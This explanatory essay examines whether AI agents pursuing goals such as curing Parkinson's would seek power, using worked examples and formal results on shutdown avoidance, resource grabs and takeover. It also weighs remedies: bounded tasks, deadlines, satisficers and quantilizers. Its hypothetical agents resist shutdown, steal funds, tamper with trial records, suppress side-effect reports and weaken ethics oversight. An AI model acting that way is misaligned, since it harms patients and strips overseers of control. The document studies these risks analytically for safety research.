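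An agent that can mine asteroids may still want the Earth, although the physicist Frank Tipler has objected that the universe holds so many resources that powerful machines would leave us alone. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. An indifferent agent would leave this energy uncollected only if collecting it took more resources than the energy was worth.

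Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible but unsurprising. He argues that everyone already knew an agent with no concern for people might treat them as he treats the coffee beans he grinds up every morning. The weight that an agent gives to the region where people live is an input to the model. Thorstad would expect the agent's designers to make that weight large, in which case the agent would move resources towards people.

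Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If a region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all the cells in that region, or all but one. If the region does count, the agent still changes it, turning cells into 1s and burning what is left over, so that at most one 0 remains.

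A large weight therefore protects people only if the goal measures what they care about. An agent that gives great weight to a hospital's patients but measures only whether they have tumours has a strong reason to interfere with them. Thorstad replies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume, without much argument, that a machine's preferences would have little to do with ours. He also suggests simple repairs, such as multiplying the value of each plan by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. If a plan gave a 0.64 chance of a cure but had an even chance of being judged catastrophic, its value would fall to 0.32, and the agent would choose the honest plan, valued at 0.40. This repair depends on the agent estimating the probability well.

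### Counting over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They took a range of possible goals and asked how many would make a given action optimal, without assuming indifference to anything.

Turner and colleagues use a standard setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. The agent moves from state to state and tries to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the best plan starting there would do. They subtract the reward for the state itself, since the agent can no longer affect it, and rescale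 the result.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down and stay in the "off" state permanently, or keep working and then choose one of three other final states: a cure for Parkinson's disease, a cure for malaria, or a finished map of the seabed. The four final states have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and no other state has a reward. For simplicity, a reward is worth the same whether it comes sooner or later.

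There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. The off state gets the 3 in six of them, and the agent does better by working in the other 18. The average reward for being off is 1.5. An agent that works can pick the best of three states, which is worth 3 in 18 cases and 2 in the other six, an average of 2.75. Working therefore leads to a more powerful position than shutting down.

The general theorem does not assume a particular set of rewards. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Shutdown is optimal under relatively few rearrangements because programmers usually represent it as a single state that leads nowhere else. If a working agent could reach 99 final states instead of three, being off would be best in only one rearrangement in 100.

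*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that the result applies to most, but not all, reward functions, under certain assumptions about symmetry in the environment. It also concerns optimal behaviour, which a trained system may not achieve.

### Dreamland

Thorstad makes three objections to using this theorem as evidence that AI systems will take power from people. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but do not prove it. An agent that likes to keep its options open might even prefer to have people around, because they give it more to do.

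Another objection uses an example that Thorstad calls Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. Once the agent enters, it can move around freely but can never leave. In the small example, replacing the off state with nine dream states makes 12 final states. If all 12 have different rewards, one of the nine dream states has the highest reward in 75 per cent of the ways to rearrange those rewards. The same counting that made shutdown look unlikely now implies that most agents would enter Dreamland.

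A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then we could easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see counting sheep and counting goats as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But if nine harmless states count as roughly one, then we can infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown depended on that number.

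Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes produces someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. Counting rearrangements would be a good guide to real agents only if training picked goals more or less at random.

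Later theorems address part of this. Clark describes a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only goals that fit the agent's training and that it could have learned. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to how people build AI systems than a count over all conceivable rewards, but it is still a mathematical argument about a set of goals, not an experiment. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also extended the original theorem to many kinds of agents that do not choose optimally.

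If we know that the agent's goal is a cure for Parkinson's disease, we do not need to count. The cure has the highest reward, and the agent keeps working because it can't reach that state while it is off. It would not choose Dreamland either, because none of the nine dreams contains a cure, and adding 9,000 more would make no difference. The critics are right that we can learn little about this agent from the count, but the agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown.

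Clark similarly answers sceptics that the goal itself gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, however common or rare such goals are. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

The count becomes relevant again if we are unsure that the agent has the goal we meant to give it. A company might train a system to find cures and end up with one that values high scores on its tests, or long lists of candidate drugs. The theorem gives some reason to think that many of these unintended goals would also favour staying in operation. The strength of that reason depends on which mistakes training tends to make, and the theorem does not cover that.

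### Would the agent pursue power?

Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, that certain things would help agents achieve their goals and that agents would pursue those things. Thorstad thinks predictions of disaster require a third, that agents would pursue power to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He uses himself as an example of how the claims differ. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes for a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

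The drug-testing example supports the claim that power would help the agent, without any averaging over strange goals. Whether the agent would pursue more money or data depends on what it has to give up to get them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow illustrates the difficulty with his own life. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources would delay the milk.

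A search for a cure usually takes much longer than a trip to the shop, so the agent has more time to benefit from early investments, but their cost still matters. Suppose the agent with $1 billion could spend $100 million, the price of one test, on an attempt to raise another billion. Without the attempt, it can run ten tests and has a 40 per cent chance of a cure. If the attempt fails, it can run nine and has a 37 per cent chance. If the attempt succeeds, it can run 19 and has a 62 per cent chance. Although a second billion would always be useful to this agent, trying to raise it is rational only if the attempt has more than about a 12 per cent chance of success.

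Gallow proves that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires, choosing between any two one-off actions, is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, he finds that the agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that give it more choices later, and, in many situations, options that preserve its present desires.

The bias towards later choices arises because waiting gives the agent more options. Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later prizes. Each later prize has an even chance of being better than today's, but today's is the best of all five only one time in five, so the agent will probably wait.

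Gallow warns against reading this as a desire to survive. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He also points out that an option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion may choose 500 million more often than 456,034, but very few will choose either.

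Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's warning of catastrophe. His result assumes that the agent's desire for each outcome is drawn independently, so we can't infer how much it likes one outcome from how much it likes another. That assumption doesn't fit an agent that wants a cure, which values all the outcomes with a cure highly and all the others hardly at all, however much they differ in other ways. The theorem describes how little we can predict when we know nothing about an agent's desires, but we know the most important thing about this agent's desires, which is that it wants a cure.

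### When is one position more powerful than another?

Tarsney also assumes that we don't know the agent's goals, but he finds more truth in the thesis. He defines power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two such positions. If the more powerful position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

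This covers several of the usual instrumental goals. An agent that stays alive can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, and it has other options too. An agent that gains information can still act as if it hadn't. Money comes close to expanding an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this requires a good deal of idealisation.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, in the way that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent would risk to gain power. If one position is better in every direction, an agent with almost any goal would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

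Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about, so being alive and idle is a different outcome from being off, and some agents will prefer being off. Tarsney's idealisation treats the two as the same, and for an agent that cares only about a cure they are, because neither brings a cure closer. Dreamland is also less of a problem for Tarsney's basic definition. It may contain more states than a laboratory, but it lacks some of what the laboratory offers, so it does not count as the more powerful position.

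This definition is strict, and most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The better position depends on the agent's goal.

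| Agent's goal | Ruling out one outcome | Tripling one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the only outcome that contains a cure | 11% chance of success | 25% |
| Avoid the only outcome that contains a pandemic | 100% | 92% |

An agent seeking a cure would choose the power to promote an outcome, while an agent guarding against a pandemic would choose the power to prevent one. We need to know the agent's goal to predict this choice, because neither position is more powerful in a sense that would settle it. This limits what the thesis can predict about AI agents in general, but less so in medicine, where we can tell from the goal which kind of power would help.

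### Comparing power with the honest plan

Carlsmith, who has defended the argument that AI systems may seek power, wrote in 2025 that people too often leave the idea of instrumental convergence vague, and that he had done so himself. An agent can have some incentive to seek power and still have better options. He therefore compares the agent's best "rogue" option, its best plan for gaining power in ways nobody intended, with its best non-rogue option.

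His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad failing would be.

The same comparison works for the agent that wants a cure. Let B be the chance of a cure under its best honest plan, S the chance after a successful grab for resources, and F the chance after a failed one. Let q be the probability that the grab succeeds, and c any cost that the agent's own goal attaches to the means. The agent goes ahead if

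qS + (1 − q)F − c > B.

If the agent fails and its operators switch it off for good, F is 0. The table shows how likely success must be before it is worth trying to seize an extra billion dollars.

| Situation | B | S | F | c | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure ends the search | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 63% |
| Failure ends the search, and the goal counts against theft | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.10 | 78% |
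| Failure ends the search, but the agent already has $2 billion | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Failure costs the agent nothing | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 | Any chance at all |

Giving the agent a larger budget for honest work makes it harder to tempt, because it has more to lose and less to gain. An agent that expects to get away with a failed attempt is much more dangerous. If nobody would notice a failed attempt to copy patient records, an agent without scruples has no reason not to try.

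One reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argued that a misaligned system would probably see very little value in its best benign alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. B in the formula would then be close to zero, and even a slim chance of success would justify the attempt. The objection is serious if training has given the system some unintended goal. It does not apply to an agent that really wants a cure and works for people who also want one, because the honest plan already gives it a good chance of getting one.

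The comparison also assumes that the agent has considered the rogue option and has time to use what it gains. Carlsmith's example is a coding task due in ten minutes, which is too soon to steal computing power and use it. A ten-year drug programme leaves plenty of time. The medical case therefore supports the claim that an agent whose only goal is a cure would pursue more resources whenever it could get them easily and safely. Often it would do this by applying for a grant.

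### How far would it go?

The claim that an agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree is much stronger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state can seek power without wanting to wipe out all its competitors, because it may also care a little about their people. Thorstad similarly argues that the theorems do not show how much an agent would sacrifice for more power.

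The drug-testing numbers give one reason to expect restraint even from an agent that cares only about the cure. With an honest budget of $20 billion, its chance of finding a cure is already 99.996 per cent. If a failed attempt to take over the world would end the search, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were higher than that. Taking over might not help much anyway. An agent that controlled every government could run more trials, but it would still have to understand the disease and wait just as long for cells to grow.

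This restraint depends on the exact goal. If the goal also counts everyone who dies before the cure arrives, the honest plan falls far short of the best possible result, and an agent that could run every trial at once has much more to gain. The restraint also weakens as a takeover becomes safer. Carlsmith considers a superintelligent agent that could take over very easily and in many ways. It would have little risk of failing and could probably find a method it didn't strongly object to. In the formula, q is close to 1 and c is close to 0, so the agent goes ahead if S is even slightly greater than B.

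Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his definition of power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for an agent that maximises expected value, and near-absolute power is almost as good. The difficulty of ranking positions matters much less for an agent with a good chance of getting such power. It will have reason to seek that power unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis.

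An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. An agent and its operators are partly in this position if they all want a cure, but they come into conflict over the means, for example when an ethics committee refuses a trial that the agent wants to run. The agent then benefits from weakening the committee, which leaves the people the committee protects worse off.

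It is an open question whether any AI system will be able to take over easily. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent could do so if AI capabilities grew very fast. Other AI systems, only somewhat weaker, would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch for misbehaviour. But those systems might also seek power, separately or together. Carlsmith therefore thinks people will probably come to depend on some combination of restricting what AI systems can do and those systems not choosing to seek power.

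## Does a goal with a finishing point remove the incentive?

Scoping, or narrowing the task that people give an agent, is one way to give it less reason to seek power. An agent asked to "end all disease" has work to do for as long as anyone is ill, while one asked to "rank these 200 compounds" may finish in an afternoon. Whether a narrower request removes the incentive to gather resources also depends on how the agent chooses among plans.

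### Five requests, from open to closed

The requests in this table run from the most open to the most closed.

| Request | What further resources would still buy |
|---|---|
| End all disease | Work on the next disease, on each new infection, and on ageing if the agent counts it as a disease |
| End Parkinson's disease | Treatment for patients the agent has not reached, and prevention of new cases |
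| Find one treatment that leaves 90 per cent of Parkinson's patients free of the disease after five years | More candidates until one works, then more certainty that it works |
| Find that treatment by the end of 2040 | The same things, but only if they arrive in time |
| Rank 200 compounds by their predicted effect on Parkinson's | Slightly better predictions, until the agent delivers the list |

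The goal "end Parkinson's disease" has no finishing point, because people would go on developing the disease unless the agent kept preventing it. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and governments still store the vaccine in case the disease returns. Finding a treatment is a smaller task because it ends with the discovery, and the agent needs to reach only enough patients for a trial, rather than every patient in the world.

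How closed the ranking task is depends on how people judge the result. If the agent's score depends on whether later experiments agree with its list, it would gain from more data, more computing power and influence over the experiments. If it only has to run a given model on the 200 compounds and print the results in order, extra resources are almost useless to it. But the list alone would not cure the disease, and people would still have to test the compounds with their own money and laboratories.

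### Why a finished task can stay open

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 MIRI talk by Soares, uses a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The score is capped, so the broom gets nothing extra for a second cauldron or for more water. But a maximiser picks the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If that probability is 99.9 per cent and the broom has resources to spare, it will use them to raise it. The broom keeps fetching water because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

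Soares points out that Mickey also left things out of the score, such as a penalty for flooding the workshop. Even if he added them, the broom would still have a reason to use any safe method of becoming more certain that the cauldron is full.

A search for a treatment has the same problem. Suppose that 372 of the 400 patients in a trial, or 93 per cent, are free of Parkinson's after five years. An agent that began with no opinion about the cure rate should now be about 98 per cent sure that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. If another 1,200 patients did equally well, it should be more than 99.99 per cent sure. It could then check for mislabelled samples, dishonest trial sites and faults in its own software.

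Checking does not make the drug work any better, so it helps only if the agent could act on a bad result. Suppose that a second trial would reveal any failure, and that the agent would then have a 40 per cent chance of finding a replacement. The second trial would add

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points, to its chance of success. Most people would think this too small a gain to justify another five-year trial. A maximiser whose goal contains only the treatment would run it.

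The wording of the request can create a stronger incentive. Suppose the agent succeeds only if patients in ordinary care are free of the disease after five years. If a regulator withdrew the drug in the third year, the agent would fail. If the chance of withdrawal is 5 per cent, preventing it could raise the agent's chance of success by up to five percentage points, about six times the gain from the second trial. The agent could try to prevent withdrawal by watching for side effects and fixing manufacturing problems, or by discouraging doctors from reporting side effects. An agent that only has to find the treatment, and succeeds once a trial confirms it, doesn't have this reason to protect the drug. It may still have a reason to tamper with the trial records if its success depends on what they show.

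These remaining doubts are small, so by Carlsmith's comparison they seldom justify a large risk. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of success has little reason to seize a laboratory if a failed attempt would lead its operators to scrap the treatment. But if nobody can undo the discovery, the agent loses nothing by trying. A bounded goal is therefore safer when a maximiser still needs people's cooperation to succeed, although that need also gives it a reason to influence them.

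An agent may also have goals besides the one in the request. Soares warns that a system with a bounded task may contain processes that maximise something else, such as the efficient use of memory. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about preferences. A person can have enough oxygen and still want to make the world better, so their preferences as a whole are never satisfied. Likewise, an AI system might meet nearly all its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant and still have a use for everything else because of one remaining goal.

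This argument assumes that the system has no other values that would discourage it from taking more. A person who wants to improve the world without limit may also care about other people's property. Still, an agent given a task with a finishing point may have other goals without one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. This might remove a source of conflict with an agent that wanted something small, but an open-ended preference can't be satisfied with few resources.

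### What a deadline changes

A deadline removes the incentive to keep rechecking, because nothing the agent does after 2040 can change whether it found the treatment by the end of that year. Gallow gives the example of an agent told to deliver milk as soon as possible, with no deadline. It has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop, but if it is a maximiser, it might keep checking afterwards that the milk arrived. Asking for the milk within ten minutes would remove that incentive too.

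Deadlines also make slow investments less useful. Suppose each test in the drug-testing example takes ten years and the agent can earn 9 per cent a year on its $1 billion. With no deadline, it could invest the money for eight years, roughly double it, and then run 20 tests instead of ten, raising its chance of a cure from 40 to 64 per cent. If it had only 12 years, it could invest for just two, which would pay for one extra test and raise the chance to 43 per cent.

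A loan or a theft that brought in another billion dollars within those two years would still raise the chance to at least 64 per cent. Honest ways of growing, such as saving or selling a first product, tend to be slow, so a deadline can rule them out and leave the dishonest ones. A deadline can also make a delay at an ethics committee much more damaging to the agent's chance of success. To report five-year results by the end of 2040, the agent has to start treating its last patient by the end of 2035.

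A deadline may also mean that the agent needs more resources at once. Suppose it wants about a 95 per cent chance of a cure. Without a deadline, it could test candidates in batches of ten, stop as soon as a batch contained a cure, and give up after six batches. It would run about 24 tests on average, at a cost of $2.4 billion, but might take 60 years. With a ten-year deadline, it would have to run 59 tests at once and have $5.9 billion at the start.

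Deadlines are most useful when they are too short for the agent to acquire resources and then use them, as with Carlsmith's ten-minute coding task. Trials of a cure take years, so the deadline for a cure can't be that short. A fixed date is still better than "as soon as possible", the request in Russell's story about cancer, because the agent then gains only a margin for error by finishing early.

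Some bounded tasks repeat. An agent that must make ten million doses of a vaccine every year has a reason not to seize a warehouse to recount this year's doses, because its operators might respond by stopping next year's production. But it also has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't make next year's doses if it is off.

### Accepting a good enough chance

The incentive to recheck comes from maximising, so another approach is to build an agent that doesn't maximise. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result passes a set threshold. For a threshold t, the number of tests it needs in the drug-testing example is

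n = ln(1 − t) / ln(0.95),

rounded up, where 0.95 is the chance that a single test fails. The agent already has money for ten.

| Threshold for the chance of a cure | Tests needed | Tests beyond the ten already funded | Extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 0 | None |
| 60% | 18 | 8 | $0.8 billion |
| 90% | 45 | 35 | $3.5 billion |
| 95% | 59 | 49 | $4.9 billion |
| 99% | 90 | 80 | $8 billion |
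| 99.9% | 135 | 125 | $12.5 billion |

A satisficer's incentive to raise money depends on how far its threshold is above what it can already achieve. At a threshold of 40 per cent, the agent has no reason to want more money. At 95 per cent, it needs 49 more tests and has the same reason as a maximiser to raise the money for them. It would stop after the 59th test, while a maximiser would go on to the 60th.

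Whoever sets the threshold may not know how large that gap is. If doubts about the biology mean that no number of tests can raise the chance of a cure above 50 per cent, a satisficer with a threshold of 60 per cent would reject every plan that only involved testing. It might look for a better theory of the disease, which would be welcome, but it might also consider plans its designers did not anticipate.

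Even a threshold that is easy to reach does not rule out extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and to accept any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan would probably meet the criterion. Bostrom, who had suggested using satisficers, acknowledged this flaw. In the medical case, running the ten funded tests and seizing every laboratory in the country both meet a threshold of 40 per cent, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer either plan.

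Its choice then depends on how it picks among plans that pass, which the threshold leaves open. If it considers cheap and familiar plans first, it will probably run the ten tests. If it picks at random from a list of three plans that use its own budget and 30 that use stolen money, it will steal ten times out of eleven. Such a list is plausible because more resources make more plans possible. Turner and Tadepalli's extension of the theorem about power covers satisficers for a similar reason.

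Stuart Armstrong raised another objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its threshold. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. The satisficer may well choose this if rewriting itself is simpler than working out a complicated plan.

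A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected result before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she became a maximiser first, she would hold out for ten, and her expected result would be nine.

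Other readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if its plan already passes the threshold. They also pointed out that some people use "satisficer" for a different design, a maximiser whose score stops rising at a certain level. Armstrong replied that satisficers of the kind he had described tend to become maximisers, while agents with a capped score are maximisers already. Soares's broom has a capped score, which is why it keeps fetching water.

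Armstrong concluded that, without very careful safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. This seems too strong for an agent that needs a 40 per cent chance of a cure and already has the money for ten tests. Becoming a maximiser would be one of many plans open to it. The argument is stronger if the agent needs 95 per cent and can afford only ten tests. It might then build another system to make the chance of a cure as high as possible, and give that system control of the budget. As one of Armstrong's readers noted, a system built to gather resources may keep doing so after the satisficer that built it is satisfied.

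### Choosing from the best of the ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a proposed way to choose among plans that makes extreme ones unlikely. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as the probability that an ordinary research team would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random. If q is 1 per cent, it behaves like a team whose plan is among the best 1 per cent of those ordinary teams would produce.

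This puts a limit on how likely any plan can become. If a plan has probability b in the base distribution, then the probability that the quantilizer chooses it is at most

b / q.

Suppose one ordinary team in a million would kidnap people for a trial. If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing this plan, however well the plan scores. A maximiser would be certain to choose it if it had the highest score. The same reasoning limits expected harm. MIRI reports that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q is 10 per cent, and at most 100 times when q is 1 per cent.

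The limit holds even if nobody has listed the harmful plans in advance, but it requires that ordinary plans do little harm on average. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats the harm as an unknown quantity that is never negative and whose average over the base distribution stays below a fixed level. Under assumptions like these, the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any design with the same limit on expected harm.

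MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer, which might reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this, seize resources or hand the work to a maximiser if such plans were very improbable under its base distribution, so the design partly answers Armstrong's objection. That answer depends on where the base distribution comes from. Many scientists now give part of their work to AI systems, so delegating a search to a powerful agent may not be improbable under a distribution based on their recent behaviour.

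A quantilizer also offers little protection against common harms. Suppose that one drug company in a hundred would leave deaths out of a safety report. With b and q both at 1 per cent, b/q is 1, so the quantilizer might leave out deaths every time. Ranbaxy's false statements to the FDA show that such conduct is plausible in the industry. An agent that learned from drug companies would need a base distribution that excluded their frauds.

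Repeated choices weaken the limit too. A one in 10,000 chance of disaster becomes a chance of almost 10 per cent over 1,000 independent choices. If the agent makes a fresh choice from the best 1 per cent at each of three stages, each stage multiplies the limit on the probability of a particular sequence of actions by 100, so all three multiply it by a million. A sequence that only one team in a million would follow could then become certain. Choosing a complete plan at the start avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps by making the agent choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

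The limit applies to good plans as well as harmful ones, which is a serious drawback if the disease is hard to cure. Suppose only one ordinary team in 100,000 would try the approach that works, and one in a million would choose a particular harmful plan. The table compares the highest probabilities a quantilizer could give to each.

| Fraction q | Harmful plan | Unusual plan that finds the cure |
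|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | Certain |

To ensure that the quantilizer chose the unusual approach, the designers would have to accept up to a one in ten chance that it would choose the harmful plan instead. If one team in a hundred would have tried the right approach, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent could choose it every time, and the chance of the harmful plan would be at most one in 10,000. Taylor and colleagues think the main problem is to find a base distribution in which a random plan is safe and a random plan from the best 1 per cent will probably succeed. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to doing ordinary research well than to finding a cure that nobody would think of.

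### Recent work on agents that do not maximise

Work by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggests that limiting how hard an agent tries matters more than giving its goal a finishing point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they studied goals that score only outcomes, such as curing cancer by any method. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable maximiser will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. That amount is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable.

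All the scores in their model already have an upper limit, so capping the score does not avoid the problem. In one example, an agent manages the software for an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which makes a disastrous blackout more likely. A target of fewer than five outages this year would not rule out this behavior.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. A person who knows that it is wrong to give strangers tumours can infer that it is also wrong to give them strokes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Their result is a warning about maximisers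 that learn their goals badly, and it may not apply to a system that understands human values well.

In the same model, an agent that knows nothing is safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably just fall over. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with very little information about its designers' wishes can do better than the uninformed one if it gives up some of its score to stay close to a safe base policy. Developers often do this with language models by keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or by stopping the training early.

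The strength of this restriction can greatly change how often the agent steals. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base policy chooses an honest plan 99.9 per cent of the time and a theft 0.1 per cent of the time. Each plan's score is its chance of finding a cure, which is 0.40 for the honest plan and 0.64 for the theft. The restricted agent multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the agent favours plans with higher scores. With λ = 10, it chooses theft about 1 per cent of the time, and with λ = 50, more than 99 per cent of the time. Marklund and colleagues prove that a good setting exists, but their proof does not give designers a way to find it.

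Researchers in the SatisfIA project are working on agents that aim for a target. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. If the target were a 40 per cent chance of a cure, a plan with a 64 per cent chance would miss it. The agent would have no reason to steal a second billion dollars, but it would also have a reason to turn down a better chance of a cure that required no extra resources, which patients would not want it to do. Setting the target for something else, such as the number of trials, might work better. Even then, an agent could seize more than it needed and leave the excess unused, so the target alone does not make it choose a modest plan.

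Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designs of this kind will be stable. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of their book's supplement, they argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little but not too much. The lazy version also has to avoid building anything that would push harder. They base this argument on repeated failures in research on the problem, which are weaker evidence than a proof that no attempt can succeed. The satisficer that builds a maximiser illustrates their worry, but a quantilizer would rarely do the same if its base distribution made delegation rare. Experiments on how language models handle bounded tasks would be better evidence about present systems than either argument.

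### Which requests lose the incentive?

Only the request to rank the 200 compounds removes almost all of a maximiser's incentive to gather resources, provided that the agent must follow a fixed procedure and gains nothing from how later experiments turn out. The request to find a treatment by the end of 2040 gives it no reason to gather resources after that date, but a strong reason to gather them quickly before then. Without the date, it could always use more resources to make success more certain. Ending one disease or all disease would leave it with work to do indefinitely.

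A satisficer doesn't need more resources for any of the five requests if it can already reach the threshold. This is much easier to arrange for finding a treatment than for ending all disease, where even a 1 per cent chance of success might require more resources than any laboratory has. The satisficer's designers would still need a rule that made it choose a modest plan. A quantilizer could attempt the larger requests without becoming much more likely to do things ordinary researchers almost never do, but it would also be unlikely to find a cure that required an idea they almost never have.

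This assumes that the agent has the goal in the request and does not also have an open-ended one. If training has given it such a goal, a narrower request changes the work it does for its operators but may not change why it seeks resources.

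## Do budgets, permissions and penalties for side effects remove it?

Narrowing the request does little for people who want a whole cure, because finding one takes years of trials however they word the goal. They could instead keep the broad goal and limit how the agent pursues it. A research team might give the agent a budget that limits the money, computing power, time or other resources it may use. The team might make the agent earn each increase in authority, or lower its score whenever a plan would change the world in ways nobody asked for.

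### A cost, a cap and an instruction

A budget can take three forms, which give an agent different incentives. It may be a penalty inside the agent's goal, so that every test lowers its score. It may be a cap that somebody else enforces, as when a bank refuses to make an eleventh payment. Or it may be an instruction that the agent has learned in training to follow, such as "run no more than ten tests".

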